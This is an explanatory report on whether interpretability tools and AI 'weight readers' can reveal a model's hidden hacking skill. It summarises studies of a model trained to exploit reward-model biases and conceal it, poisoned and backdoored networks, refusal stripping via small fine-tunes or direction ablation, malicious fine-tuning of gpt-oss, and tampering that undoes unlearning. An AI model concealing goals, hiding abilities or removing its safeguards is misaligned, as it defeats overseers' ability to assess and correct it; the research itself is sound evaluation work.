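A loss of 2.84 instead of 2.71 means that the probability given to the correct next token is about 12 per cent lower, as a geometric average (*e*^−0.13 ≈ 0.88). An approximation this rough could easily hide the difference between a model that gets 99 per cent of an operation's steps right and one that gets 95 per cent right. The divided model also did poorly when a search looked for pieces whose removal would harm its predictions. Its predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps of search, and by 40 after 320 steps. Some of the pieces marked as unneeded must therefore matter in combination, though Bushnaq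 and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack.

Even so, they could follow how pieces of weights worked together to close a bracket or to choose between "his" and "her". They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit worked as intended. Both results support the idea that training produces parts people can recognise.

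In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. They tie each part of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, which narrows down the possible ways to divide the weights. The mechanisms they recovered include a known one that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. This is an advance in scale, but closing brackets and picking names each involve predicting only a single token.

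### Concepts, facts and skills

An inspector who finds something about hacking inside a model may have found a concept, a fact or a skill. A model represents a concept if its activations differ systematically when the concept applies, for instance when code copies data without checking its length. It contains a related fact, such as that the excess data may overwrite the program's return address, if it can supply that fact when it is relevant. It has the skill if it can find such a flaw in a large program, write an exploit that works despite the system's protections, and use it to get further into a network.

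Probes and autoencoders are good at finding concepts, but a model can have a concept without the skill to use it. If a network were trained only to sort code into "safe" and "unsafe", a probe could detect unsafe copying in its activations with perfect accuracy, yet the network could not attack anything because it could not write code. Language models can write code, but a probe would still give the same score to two models that both recognise 95 per cent of unsafe copies, even if they differed in their ability to exploit them.

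| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the flaw | 95% | 95% |
| Then writes a working exploit | 20% | 80% |
| Then completes the operation | 10% | 50% |
| Overall success | 2% | 38% |

The inspector would rate them as equal, although B succeeds 20 times as often. To tell them apart, a probe would have to detect whatever makes the later steps reliable. That may include ordinary habits unrelated to unsafe copying, such as checking that a command worked.

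Interpretability can sometimes uncover facts a model has learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training text included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in the software that scores models' answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. The study sometimes appeared in the output of natural-language autoencoders, even on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" An automated auditor could use these autoencoders to find out why the model behaved oddly without seeing its training data, but could not do so reliably with sparse autoencoders. An inspector might similarly discover that a model had learned about an unpublished flaw in a widely used program. But autoencoders trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual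 biases and not the general idea behind them, so failing to find a fact is weak evidence that the model has not learned it.

A model can also have a skill without an inspector being able to read any concept behind it. In one test with the Jacobian lens, Claude continued a past-tense passage with a suitable word, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. When the researchers asked what time period the events took place in, "past" did appear while Claude was reading the same passage. Claude used the tense correctly both times. It may likewise use a sound attack method without any word for that method becoming visible.

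*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) identifies a further problem with every method based on activations. These methods describe what a model computes on a given input, so they cannot reveal a general ability unless the inspector knows which inputs to try. For hacking, the obvious inputs are vulnerable programs and networks. An inspector who has assembled them and can run the model has most of what is needed to test its hacking ability directly. An ability that appears only after a secret trigger would be an exception, because these inputs alone would not elicit it. Kabra and colleagues try to avoid the problem by training a language model to read a network's weights, but so far they have done this only with very small networks.

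### Is hacking a separate skill?

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, the model may have no separate part for hacking, because it would use the same machinery to repair a program and to break into one. That would make the skill harder to find with interpretability.

The account is plausible. To exploit a flaw, an agent has to read code, form a hypothesis, test it and work out why the test failed, as a programmer does when fixing a bug. AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large token budgets also points to a general ability to keep track of long tasks. But this is a developer's explanation of its own model, and outsiders cannot examine the training data. Even a matching rise in hacking and programming scores would not confirm the explanation, because the developer could have been adding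 security exercises at the same time. Targeted training does seem to help, as it did when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on 33 of its own successful runs. But so few examples probably taught the model little about security, and may mainly have helped it use skills it already had.

A cleaner test would compare two models with the same training, except that one never saw text about attacks. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, describes a similar test in biology. Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on tests of dangerous knowledge but kept their general abilities. They stayed well below the unfiltered model even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had missed.

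This is good evidence that a body of knowledge can be left out of a model's weights, and that putting it back takes some effort. The filtered models could still reason with the information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

Hacking is probably harder to separate out than this. An agent in a scaffold can often download a server's manual or a public report of its flaws, so leaving these out of the training text would barely limit it. To find an unreported flaw, it needs to understand how programs handle memory and passwords, which ordinary programmers discuss all the time. A filter that removed this material would also leave the model unable to write secure software. A filter might still remove specialised knowledge, such as how to defeat a particular protection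 in the Linux kernel, and so weaken the model at one stage of an attack.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, through further training or changes to the model's internals. If researchers could reliably delete hacking and nothing else, they would have shown that the skill has a location in the model. Smith and colleagues list an attempt at unlearning with sparse autoencoders among the negative results that made them less optimistic about sparse autoencoders. Refusals are much easier to remove. People routinely strip them from open models and publish the results, and the dangerous knowledge remains. An inspector may therefore be able to find the part of a model that makes it refuse to hack, but finding that part would not show how well the model can hack.

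Most likely, some specialised facts and techniques are stored in fairly specific parts of the model, while the ability to combine them over a long operation is spread through its general abilities. If so, an inspector might find signs of security training but would have to judge most of the skill from the model as a whole.

### How far researchers expect to get

Many researchers have given up on fully reverse engineering a large model. Smith and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders will transform the field, and they are not sure that a model has a single set of "true" concepts. Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team and took part in that work, once hoped for full reverse engineering but had adopted a more modest aim by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast. Wiblin's introduction suggests that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be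 useful, provided other methods fill the gaps.

That standard suits monitoring a model for signs of deception, because a deceptive plan may leave many traces and the monitor needs to catch only one. It is less suited to estimating hacking skill. If an operation depends on 50 consecutive steps, the missing tenth could include the weakness that makes the model fail or the technique that lets it succeed.

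Others still think full understanding is worth pursuing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that claims of the project's failure are exaggerated, and cites circuits that are becoming simpler and more faithful to what the network does. Progress in parameter decomposition gives this view some support. Earlier versions worked mainly on toy networks, but researchers applied the method to a complete small language model in April 2026 and had it working on an 8-billion-weight model by September. The two 2026 papers use different techniques and tests, however, so the increase in model size does not show how fast understanding is growing.

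Automation could speed this up. Language models already label features, and the auditor that investigated the altered Haiku 3.5 was a language model that chose its own questions and read the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope to train more general models that translate between activations and words and could eventually predict the result of an experiment on a network without anyone running it. Such a model would be valuable to a rival if it could also predict the results of attacks. But the rival would still need to check its predictions against real runs, because today's descriptions can be fluent but wrong.

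Smith and colleagues judged their autoencoders by whether they could beat a simpler method at a practical task. For hacking ability, the simpler method is to run the model on a set of challenges, which a state can do with few resources. By that standard, a measure of the model's internals would be useful only if it predicted the result of a long operation better than the challenges do, or worked where an inspector cannot run them.

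## Can one AI model read the weights of another?

An inspector who cannot run a model might show its weights to a second AI model and ask what they do. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in a blog post that this can work on small networks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 17,000 weights as plain text and asked which game the network played. Astra correctly answered Pong, with no tools, no way to run the network and no list of games to choose from.

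Takehi and his colleagues use the term weight-space programming for any use of a general-purpose language model to read, edit or write another network's weights directly, without the usual training. Their post attracted a lot of attention, and within weeks several groups had repeated the experiments or designed harder ones. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, some people hoped that AI systems could help them look inside future models and catch misbehaviour early.

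### What Astra had besides the weights

The post describes eight experiments, and in some of them Astra had much more than a list of numbers. Three involved writing new networks or repairing the controller of a simulated car. The other five tested what Astra could find out about an existing network, or whether it could improve a language model. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises all eight and repeats them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks.

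| Task | Astra's tools | Did the network run? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | None | No | Right for all 4 networks |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | None | No | Right for all 3 generators |
| Name the language a small text model learned, and find the parts that copy earlier text | Python | No | Right for all 3 models |
| Pick the sycophantic model from a pair | Python | No | Right in 0 of 4 attempts |
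| Pick the sycophantic model from a pair | Python and attention patterns | Yes | Right for all 3 pairs |
| Improve a small language model's maths | Python and practice problems | Yes | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent |

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. The models in those pairs were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with about 270 million weights. Astra could not distinguish them by reading their weights, but it succeeded once it could write prompts and see which earlier tokens the models attended to.

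Calculations on weight matrices in Python still count as static reading, but in the last two rows Astra could also observe the network running. The most widely reported result, the improvement in maths, is in one of these rows. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a critic, Matthew Honnibal, who counted only three of the eight experiments as using raw weights alone.

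### Reading a game from the first layer

Each game network takes in a set of 10 by 10 grids, one for each kind of object, such as the player, moving objects, targets and obstacles. The prompt given to Astra identified each grid, so every weight in the first layer could be matched to a square and a kind of object. A training step changes each of these weights in proportion to its input. If the player never stands on a square, that input is always zero, and the weights attached to it keep their small starting values. The larger weights therefore form a rough map of where things appear. In Pong the player's map is a single column, because the paddle only moves up and down, and in Breakout it is a row.

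People can read these maps too. The blogger Sean Goedecke made them visible by plotting the sizes of the first-layer weights with a few lines of code. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute made similar plots and found Breakout's paddle and Pac-Man's maze easy to spot.

The team also repeated the test, and Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 trials, three for each of the four networks. When the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they had used the arrangement of the weights and not just statistics such as their average size.

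To test how much Astra could read beyond the layout, the team trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT experiment. For one of them, Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes in their three-by-three grid and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network with less training had used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it reported that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually whacks it by choosing the "do nothing" action.

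In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a descent past moving hazards to a moving target, but it never identified the hazards as the ship's shots, and it called the game Frogger. In the third game, the player cannot leave the middle row and shoots up and down. Astra identified this in one of three runs. It inferred that the "up" and "down" actions must do something other than move the player because they had strong weights.

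Astra could recover where things were, but it mostly missed how the games worked. Hacking skill is more like knowing how a game works. The rows of a language model's first layer correspond to tokens rather than positions on a board, so a similar analysis might show which tokens appeared in the model's training data, but not what the model can do with them.

### Filling gaps with familiar answers

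Kundu removed the map by training networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts. It was always right about Pong and Freeway, usually right about Breakout and never right about Ms. Pac-Man. Its explanations show that it used the weights to find the bytes the network responded to most strongly, and often remembered what those bytes mean in a particular game. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but could not match them to any game it remembered.

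In another of Kundu's tests, the shape of the network misled Claude. Kundu padded four simple control networks to have eight inputs and four outputs each. A well-known task called LunarLander has the same shape, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. Claude did recognise every untrained network as untrained, so its answers depended at least partly on the weights.

Ahmed's *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* examined the same weakness using image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as text and had no tools. Some of its arithmetic was impressive. It worked out that one network had stopped training after three steps by using a running estimate of variance stored in the file. The estimate starts at 1 and keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step. If new data add little, it should be near 0.9³ = 0.729 after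 three steps, and Claude found values close to that.

Claude was much less reliable at identifying what the networks classified. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has four classes of vehicle and six of animal, and Claude could tell from the last layer which outputs belonged together. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Claude found the two groups in their new positions but named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. It also concluded that a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy was an animal classifier. It labelled the output for trees "frog", apparently because a feature that favoured that output responded to green.

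Most of these tests were single runs, and a model without a calculator may be unable to follow 125,000 weights through a network in one reply. The tests still show a problem with asking a language model to judge a frontier model's hacking ability from its weights. The language model has learned from its training what Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek have published about their models. If it recognises a file's general design, it may give a plausible estimate of hacking ability that depends little on the weights.

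### Reading structure and computation

Some results extend beyond the first layer. In the text-model experiment, the researchers removed the parts that connect the model to characters, which left about 7 million weights in four middle layers. The task was to find copying heads. A head is one of several units that carry out the attention step in parallel. If a text contains "qu" and later another "q", a copying head retrieves the character that followed the first "q" and makes "u" more likely to come next.

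The weights contain enough information to find such heads by multiplication. If *x* is the list of numbers for the current character and *y* the list for an earlier one, a head scores the earlier character's relevance as

(*W*_Q *x*) · (*W*_K *y*) = *x*ᵀ(*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K)*y*,

where *W*_Q and *W*_K are two of the head's weight matrices. The product in the brackets does not depend on the text, so an analyst can calculate it from the file. A second product describes what the head writes into the list. A copying head needs help from an earlier head that records, for each character, which character came before it. If multiplying what the earlier head writes into what the later head looks for gives a much larger result than random matrices would, the two probably work together.

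Claude Opus 5.5 used this method without a hint from Kundu, and it found the main copying head in all 15 runs. It also named some weaker heads. It said the training language was "English" every time, although Kundu had trained the three models on English, Python code and Japanese in Roman letters. Astra had identified all three languages in the original experiment.

The most complete reading so far is of a network that Astra itself wrote to play Breakout. Goworek and colleagues gave the network's weights and the game's source code to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each for an equivalent program. They let the models do calculations in Python but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Each model wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the team tested.

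This result and the copying heads show that some weights can be read. But the Breakout network was unusually easy to read, because only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero and Astra had planned what each unit would do. Ordinary training leaves nearly all of a network's weights nonzero, and nobody plans what each unit will do.

Kumar and Najan swapped readout weights in neural networks and gave the altered networks to language models. For the inputs that the swap affected, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, predicted the altered network's answer 90.6 per cent of the time and the original answer 1 per cent of the time. A DeepSeek model also mostly predicted the altered network's answers. With its written reasoning switched off, Qwen showed no sign of using the weights, which suggests that it had been working through the forward pass step by step.

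In *Weight Oracles* (October 2026), Kabra and colleagues trained a language model specifically to read weights. In the first half of the study, the target networks had one layer and about 2,000 weights, and they sorted short sequences of tokens into ten classes. The model received a target's weights and an input and had to predict the output, which is closer to running a network by hand than to reading its file.

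When the reader had to compute a whole feed-forward step at once, its accuracy got stuck at 45 per cent. Such a step adds its result to its input, and a classifier that used only the input scored 45.1 per cent, so the reader had probably learned to ignore the weights too. The researchers then split the forward pass into five multiplications, which the reader carried out while ordinary code did everything in between. The reader reached 99 per cent accuracy on networks it had not seen before, though code could have done the multiplications faster and without errors. The results show that a language model can learn to use weights as data but has trouble chaining the steps together.

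### Finding a poisoned model

An inspector would usually want to know about a hidden property of a network, not its output for one input. Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could detect such a property, using pairs of 190-million-weight language models built to the open Olmo 3 design. They left one model in each pair clean and poisoned the other with training examples that made it write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They put the weights of both in a folder as plain text, told Astra that one of the models was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could read and write files but could not run code.

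In one version, the team mixed poisoned examples in throughout training, and Astra chose the right model in 10 of 10 runs. In the other, the team took the clean model and trained it a little further on poisoned examples. Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and guessing would do at least as well about 17 per cent of the time.

Even when Astra chose correctly, its reasons were partly wrong. In the easier version, it noticed that some tokens that are very rare in normal text had trained weights in one model and apparently untouched weights in the other. It concluded that these tokens triggered the attack, but they had more likely appeared in the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary. In the harder version, Astra mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop writing early, which was also wrong.

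The team then made four adapters, small sets of added weights, for the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two gave it harmless personalities, one that explained everything as if to a child and one that was gloomy. The other two were malicious, one making it lie constantly and the other making it run a scam. Given one harmless and one malicious adapter, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 trials. Guessing would get at least 23 right only about 1 per cent of the time, but the trials reused the same four adapters, so they are weaker evidence than 32 separate pairs would be.

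Another test used adapters that inserted malicious links or refused all requests, but only after a keyword. Astra picked the right adapter in 13 of 32 trials at one level of reasoning effort and 17 of 32 at a higher one, which is no better than guessing. It did not find a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these audits. The Turing Institute team did all its work in three days, and most of its results are based on a few runs.

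In Kundu's replication, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on sycophancy, where Astra had failed in the original. Claude picked the sycophantic version of Gemma 3 270M in all 6 attempts without running either version. Kundu had trained new pairs for the test and supplied the vocabulary and the table that links tokens to weights. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

In all of these audits, the auditor had to choose between two similar models and knew that one of them was bad. A rival that steals a model's weights usually has no clean copy to compare them with and no assurance that there is anything to find.

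In the second half of *Weight Oracles*, Kabra and colleagues dropped the comparison and trained their reader to answer 17 simple questions about a single small network, such as whether it had dead neurons or an unusually strong pathway through its attention step. The training networks had various harmless defects, but none had a backdoor. They then gave the reader 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors, and combined its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score.

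The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The reader scored 0.93 on the standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds, including some designed to leave little trace in the weights. The best simple statistic almost matched or beat the reader on two of the four but was close to guessing on the other two. The reader's main advantage was therefore that it worked moderately well on all four.

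At a threshold that caught 94 per cent of the standard backdoors, the reader also wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. Suppose an inspector checked 10,000 networks, of which 100 had backdoors. The reader would flag 94 of those and 1,980 clean ones, so fewer than one in 20 flagged networks would have a backdoor. It could still help the inspector decide which networks to test first, but it detects unusual patterns that tend to accompany a backdoor and does not reveal what the backdoor does.

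### Is an ability blocked or missing?

Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights. The model had done very badly on MATH-500, a set of 500 hard maths problems, because 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, often by repeating the same reasoning. Astra ran it on practice problems and traced the repetition to a single direction in the activations, produced by the feed-forward steps of two layers. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of weights in each of the two layers, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

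Only 33.1 per cent of the answers now reached the limit, and the score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Qwen could already solve many of the problems without learning any maths from Astra, but the repetition had stopped it from finishing.

Kundu obtained a similar gain with a different method. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same kind of access and raised the score from 6.7 per cent to between 51 and 58 per cent, depending on how often it could run Qwen on practice problems. It changed Qwen's final token scores instead of the internal direction, making "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely, and scaling all the token scores down. Halving every token score has the same effect as doubling the temperature, a setting outside the weights that controls how random the choice of token is. The scaling alone raised the result to about 21 or 22 per cent, so anyone could have obtained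 part of the improvement by running Qwen with better settings.

Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M's maths by editing its weights. In Kundu's test, the score changed by −0.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.9 to 0.2). Gemma rarely gets stuck in loops, and it seems to have mostly lacked the ability that was blocked in Qwen. Editing weights to add a skill the model never learned is much harder than editing them to remove an obstacle.

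Astra found what was wrong with Qwen by running it. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests whether language models can tell a blocked ability from a missing one without running the network. It has 42 tasks on networks of between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. Ten are reading tasks, such as naming what a small network does or working out from the change in a model's weights what it learned in fine-tuning. In five others, the language model is asked to add an ability to a network by editing a few weights. It has to make the edit if the ability is only blocked, and refuse if the network never had the necessary knowledge.

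To keep a reader from running the network in such a test, the benchmark's software traces each calculation and looks for the sequence of steps that makes up a forward pass. A limit on the amount of computation would not work, because some permitted calculations on a weight matrix take more than a forward pass does.

| Reader | Reading tasks | Blocked or missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.928 | 0.260 |
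| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 | 0.492 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 | 0.491 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.470 | 0.181 |

The maximum score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5 on the tasks in the last column, where the reader must say whether an ability is blocked or missing. The three Claude models did no better than guessing on these tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the best reader, scored well below it. That does not necessarily mean GPT-6.1 Sol was systematically wrong, because a run also counts as zero if it ends without a valid answer or if the software suspects a breach of the rules, and nobody had yet reviewed the suspected breaches. Marasini and colleagues therefore treat all the scores as lower bounds. The scores are also imprecise because there were only five such tasks, but none of them is evidence that a reader could tell a blocked ability from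 a missing one.

This distinction is the part of the benchmark that matters most for a hidden cyber capability. Suppose two models fail every attempt on a cyber range. One never learned to write an exploit, while the other can write one but refuses, gets stuck in loops or garbles its tool calls. The first would need much more training to become dangerous. The second might need only a small edit, a little fine-tuning or a better scaffold, and its owner may already have a version without the obstacle.

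A reader that could use the weights to tell these cases apart would provide information that a failed test cannot. At present, a rival has to remove the likely obstacles one by one and test the model again. Real cases will also be less clear-cut than the benchmark's. A model may have most of the skills for an operation but lack one, so removing its refusals would help only until it needed the missing skill.

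### From thousands of weights to a trillion

The networks in these experiments vary enormously in size, but even the largest is small beside DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Network | Weights | DeepSeek-V4-Pro is larger by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| *Weight Oracles* targets | 2,000 | 800 million |
| MIT game networks | 17,000 | 94 million |
| Ahmed's image classifiers | 125,000 | 13 million |
| Text models with copying heads | 7 million | 230,000 |
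| Olmo 3 models in the poisoning test | 190 million | 8,400 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | 2,000 |
| Largest in WeightBench | 7 billion | 230 |

For a model without tools, a network can become harder to read at just a few thousand weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse at 3,457. In one of Kumar and Najan's tests, a frontier model whose identity they could not confirm perfectly predicted the outputs of networks with up to 4,099 weights. The text it generated grew from about 690 tokens for the smallest network to about 14,400 for the largest, as one would expect if it was calculating each forward pass number by number.

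A frontier model's weights, printed as text, would also be far too long for another model to read at once. Each weight takes about 2.6 tokens in the more compact format that Kundu used, so the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would come to about 4 trillion tokens. At the $4 per million input tokens that Kundu paid, reading them once would cost about $17 million. A state could afford that, and a format designed for four-bit weights would be cheaper. But a model with a context window of a million tokens could take in only about 380,000 weights at a time, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's vocabulary table alone. It would have to keep track of earlier pieces and work out how millions of them fit together.

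With Python, the reader can leave the numbers in the file and calculate only what it needs. Both models found copying heads among 7 million weights this way, and the approach could extend to much larger networks. But the reader must know what to calculate. Years earlier, researchers had described copying heads and how to recognise them from the weights. Nobody has published an equivalent description of what makes a model good at exploiting software. According to the Hindustan Times article, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had been trained on people's earlier experiments of this kind.

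AI models have quickly become better at reading weights, however. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, whereas Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right. The best open models are nearly as good on the easiest task. Kimi-K3.1-Pro named the game in 11 of 12 trials, so a state without access to the leading American models could already do some of this reading. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well on shuffled weights as on real ones, which suggests that it was mostly guessing.

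None of these experiments asked a reader to estimate how often a model would succeed at a long task such as an attack on a network. *Weight Oracles* came closest, with a question about the general accuracy of a 2,000-weight classifier, which makes each decision in a single forward pass. So far, language models have identified familiar networks, found some known structures and noticed signs of unusual training, all in networks much smaller than those a rival state would worry about.

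## Can weights hide an ability from someone who holds them?

Developers train most released models to refuse dangerous requests, which hides some of what the models can do. Anyone who has the weights can easily undo this. An owner who expects a rival to examine the model could also hide an ability deliberately, and testers have found deliberate hiding much harder to detect.

### Refusals leave the knowledge in place

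In 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measured how much refusals conceal. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 405 billion weights. They measured each model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They took whichever of the four answers the model gave the highest probability, so it could not lower its score by refusing. They then measured compliance, the share of openly harmful requests that the model answered, using 516 requests about cyber attacks and several hundred about biological and chemical weapons. They combined the two:

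effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the model's refusals. One way to remove them was to fine-tune the model on just 51 harmful requests with helpful answers. The table shows Llama's cyber results before and after this fine-tuning. The products are calculated from the rounded scores.

| Weights | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
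|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.03 → 0.60 | 0.01 → 0.21 |
| 3 billion | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.20 |
| 8 billion | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.01 → 0.80 | 0.00 → 0.35 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.12 → 0.82 | 0.07 → 0.46 |
| 405 billion | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.05 → 0.87 | 0.03 → 0.54 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the safety training had affected which requests the models answered but not their underlying knowledge. The gap mostly grows with size, because larger models have more knowledge for refusals to conceal. The smallest Qwen model had no gap on cyber questions, since it already complied with 73 per cent of the requests.

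The product is a crude measure. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, so a model that knew nothing but answered every request would score 0.25, more than the two smallest Llama models scored after fine-tuning. The cyber questions test knowledge, such as how Windows stores passwords, so a model can answer them without being able to carry out an attack.

Removing refusals can also damage a model. Fine-tuning on the 51 examples reduced the 8-billion-weight model's score on harmless trivia questions from 93 to 70 per cent. A second method, which edits the weights to suppress an internal direction associated with refusal, left the score at 92 per cent. A rival who used the first method and then tested the model might underestimate its ability because the fine-tuning had damaged it.

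### How OpenAI estimated the worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI needed to know what others could do with it. OpenAI had the weights, the training data and the people who had trained the model, but it still estimated the worst case by training a copy to be as good at hacking as possible and then running it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

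The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For the cyber version, they then used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving the model a terminal, standard hacking tools and a web browser. They held back professional-level challenges and five small cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty, for the final test. They compared the model only with OpenAI's own o3, which the company had already judged to be well below the High level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

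The training helped very little. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on the cyber tests. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the hacking-trained version 3 percentage points behind o3 on the held-out challenges, where a challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. No model completed any of the cyber ranges unaided. The paper implies that some succeeded when given hints, but the model card reports that none did.

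Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. The browser did not help much because the trained model did not try to use it in 74 per cent of cases and found something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, making errors with tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general agent work, and further training on 264 hacking challenges added little.

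They also tried other ways to raise the scores. Fine-tuning on successful runs by a stronger model did not help, and having the model choose the best of several possible next commands helped only a little. No method added more than four percentage points. To estimate the effect of retrying, they fitted the formula

share solved after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. With α = 1 the attempts are independent. The fitted curve reached 75 per cent of the professional challenges after 367 attempts. An attacker could afford that many while practising in private, but would probably attract attention by making them on a live network.

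This is about as thorough an estimate as a developer has published for an open model, but it has gaps. The training challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffold was simple. According to the model card, the scores are probably lower bounds. A state could also spend more than the imagined attacker and train the model on its own hackers' work.

METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 9 of them. One recommendation was to report how many failures were refusals and how many were due to inability, since these call for different responses. OpenAI did not ask METR what better-resourced actors could achieve, and it accepted only proposals it could carry out in 14 working days. METR also noted that OpenAI had published no clear criteria for the High level,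 so outsiders could not check how far the model was below that level.

The scores themselves are now of mainly historical interest, since Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step network attack by April 2026.

### What changing the model adds

Testing with prompts gives only a lower bound. If *s*(*x*) is how well a model does when given the input *x*, and a tester tries a set of inputs *T* out of all possible inputs *X*, then

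max of *s*(*x*) over *T* ≤ max of *s*(*x*) over *X*.

The tester can raise the measured capability by trying more prompts, but cannot tell how far it still is from the model's actual capability. Someone with the weights can also go beyond prompting with a tampering attack, which involves changing the model's weights or activations and then measuring what the model can do. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare this to testing a building under a heavier load than it will ever have to bear.

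Researchers used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had answered 70 per cent of a set of questions on the subject correctly. Accuracy fell to between 24 and 32 per cent, about the level of guessing. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it only to between 27 and 39 per cent, so a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. The best of six tampering attacks raised it to between 57 and 71 per cent for seven of the eight methods. The eighth method held accuracy to 36 per cent, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

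Fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 training steps. This suggests that the unlearning had mostly blocked access to the knowledge, because teaching a model a subject from nothing normally takes much longer. By contrast, models whose developers had filtered biological-weapons text out of the training data stayed weak on the subject even after training on 300 million tokens of that text. The amount of training needed to bring out an ability is therefore some evidence of whether it was hidden or missing, although there is no sharp line between the two. A rival can collect this evidence only by training and running the model.

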